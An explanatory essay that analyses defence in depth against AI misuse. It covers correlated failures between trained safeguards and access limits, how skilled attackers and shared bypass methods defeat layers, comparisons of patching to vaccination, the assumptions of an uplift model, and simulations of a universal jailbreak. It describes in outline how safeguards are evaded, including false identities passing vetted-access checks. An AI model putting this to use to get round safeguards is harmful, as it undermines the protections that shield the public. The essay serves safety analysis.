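Adding layers helps most when they fail independently. If two layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both fail 1% of the time. If the second layer fails in half of the cases where the first does, both fail 5% of the time. If the same flaw defeats both, both fail 10% of the time and the second layer adds nothing.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* uses the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which harm occurs when the holes in every layer of protection line up. Accidents happen by chance, but an attacker can search for requests that get through every layer, so even layers that fail independently on ordinary requests may not stop them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past both layers, 50 independent attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one success.

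Nuclear safety engineers design their layers differently so that one weakness is less likely to affect them all. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends the same principle for AI but cautions that many specific measures from nuclear power do not carry over. Nuclear accidents typically follow a standard sequence, in which the core melts and then radioactive material escapes. Engineers therefore know what each barrier has to stop, but people who misuse AI can choose a different sequence.

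Trained safeguards and access limits differ in design. A cleverly worded prompt can get past a refusal, but it does not help anyone pass an identity check, which depends on the person rather than the request. This is an advantage over using two classifiers trained on the same examples, which may well miss the same things. But some failures still affect both layers, as in the earlier cases of stolen weights and of bans that depend on refusals.

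A developer can also create a shared weakness by accident. When a programme gives vetted security teams weaker safeguards, the identity check determines how much the model will refuse, so someone who passes it with a false identity also gets past some of the trained safeguards. The programme may still be worthwhile for honest users, but its safety can't be calculated by multiplying the two layers' failure rates as if they were independent.

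The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* groups accidents, malfunctions and malicious use together as the risks that defence in depth is meant to prevent. It cautions that the approach is not generally enough for systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market or dependence on a few AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the caution and describes the layers as independent. Independence is a much safer assumption for accidents than for malicious use, because an attacker has a reason to look for a weakness the layers share.

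### People with little skill or patience

Many people who would misuse AI are not capable adversaries. They may try an obvious approach, fail and lose interest. Against them, trained safeguards and access limits work much as they would against a hazard that does not adapt, and together they can prevent a lot of misuse.

How much harm trained safeguards and access limits prevent depends on whom they stop. In an invented case, 1,000 people would misuse a model, 950 of them casual and 50 skilled. Together, the safeguards and limits stop 95% of the casual misusers and 20% of the skilled ones, so about 88 people succeed instead of 1,000, a reduction of 91%. But if each skilled person would do 20 times as much harm as a casual one, total harm falls by only 57%.

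The number of people stopped is a reasonable guide to how much harm safeguards prevent when many casual users can each hurt someone, as with fake sexual images. It is less reliable for biological weapons, because a single skilled person could cause most of the harm.

Casual misusers can also benefit from other people's skill. If one of the 50 skilled misusers published a method that made every casual misuser equally hard to stop, 800 of the 1,000 people would succeed instead of 88. The developer would then have to block the method before most casual misusers could use it.

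### Patches and updated vaccines

Defenders adapt as well. When a developer learns of a flaw, it can train the model to resist attacks that exploit it, much as a manufacturer updates a vaccine for a new variant. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, attempts to bypass safeguards were succeeding slightly less often, although attackers still routinely devised new methods that worked.

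AI developers can update their models much faster than a country can vaccinate its population. Van Egeren and colleagues calculated how quickly the United States would have to vaccinate people to prevent a new variant from producing another. They assumed that a perfectly effective vaccine was ready as soon as the variant appeared and that 30% of people were already immune. Even then, if the variant spread as easily as the original virus, the country would have to vaccinate more than 1% of its population, or over 3 million people, every day. A more infectious variant or a less effective vaccine would require a faster campaign. The hypothetical developer in the safety case updates every hosted copy of its model once a day.

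A fast update may still be narrow. A vaccine for one variant may protect poorly against the next, and a patch may block one version of a method but not a variation on it. An attacker can test a variation immediately, whereas a virus changes only when the right mutation occurs. Patching therefore works best if each update removes the underlying weakness.

The safety case includes a way to test this. If red teams rarely find a flaw, a developer learns little about how well its patches work. The developer can therefore make several variations of each flaw a tester finds and give them to different testers to continue from. The average of how far they get before the next update depends less on luck than a single tester's result.

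Van Egeren and colleagues concluded that vaccines alone could not stop new variants from emerging while transmission remained high, even if everyone received several doses a year. Limits on contact would slow the virus's evolution as well as its spread. The equivalent claim for AI is that developers must combine patches with access limits to slow the discovery of new flaws. That is plausible for people who can learn only by using the guarded model, but less so for those who can practise elsewhere.

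### What the uplift model assumes about behaviour

The uplift model in the safety case estimates how much risk an AI assistant adds, based on how long safeguards delay a misuser. It accounts for some adaptation, because red team members can change their approach after a failure, look for new methods online and keep trying for months. They are also more skilled on average than the novices the safety case is about. But the model holds the rest of people's behaviour fixed.

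| Assumption | How people could depart from it | Likely error in estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are evenly spread | News of a flaw encourages more people to try at once | Too low |
| Attempts are independent | One person shares a method with others | Too low |
| People make the same requests as they would without safeguards | They get some of the answers elsewhere | Too low |
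| People do not benefit from extra requests in a day | They hurry to use a flaw before the developer fixes it | Too low |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | Fear of being reported deters some people | Too high |

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* accepts that some of its assumptions are false but argues that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that they overstate the risk, for example by assuming more attempts than it expects. Being conservative about substitution is harder, because the developer has to know what other models can do now and will be able to do later.

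In the earlier worked example, a person needed 100 answers, and the two layers together raised the time required from 10 days to 90. If they can get 60 of those answers from an unguarded model that is just as fast, they need only 40 from the guarded one. Trained safeguards then add 20 days instead of 50, and bans add 12 instead of 30, so the attempt takes 42 days in total. If people are willing to spend an average of 30 days, as before, the share who persist rises from 5% to 25%.

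The two layers still work better together than either alone in this case, since 37% would persist with only trained safeguards and 48% with only bans. But a developer that tolerated at most 100 successes per 1,000 attempts would now miss its target, with 247 successes instead of 50.

Substitution can also make a model look safe without reducing harm. Uplift counts only the harm that the assistant adds, so it shrinks if a capable unguarded model lets people do more harm without the assistant. The developer's safety case then becomes easier to make, even though total harm may have risen. Uplift is a fair measure of what the developer adds, but it doesn't measure whether misuse as a whole is under control.

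### When safeguards suddenly fail

The safety case also simulates the release of a method that gets every harmful request past the safeguards. People begin their attempts at random times, and from a chosen day the AI model behaves as if it had no safeguards. Those partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue faster.

Risk rises gradually because an attempt still takes time. With the example settings, risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold. The developer had promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it had two months to notice the problem.

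Access limits do not have to resist every attack if the developer can tighten them faster than people can use a new one. This is the best reply to the worry that one flaw could undo all the safeguards. England responded similarly when the Delta variant appeared, keeping its contact limits for another four weeks.

However, the three-month figure depends on the simulation's settings, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* calls the choice of one month arbitrary. The simulation also assumes that the released method does not change how many people try or when they start. If risk rises steadily, it would have to rise three times as fast to reach the threshold in one month. News of a method that works for everyone might speed it up that much, especially if people had been waiting for one.

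In the simulation, people start at random times and are at different stages when the safeguards fail. But an adaptive adversary could finish all the work that does not require the model beforehand, and might then need only a few days once a flaw appeared. According to the safety case, a response time of one month is too slow if a flaw lets people cause large-scale harm within days.

Developers can act much faster than that when they have to, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two models at about 90 minutes' notice in June 2026. Withdrawing a model that quickly would stop most people from exploiting a newly published flaw, if Anthropic knew about the flaw. Withdrawal could not retrieve answers people had already collected or stop them from continuing with another model.
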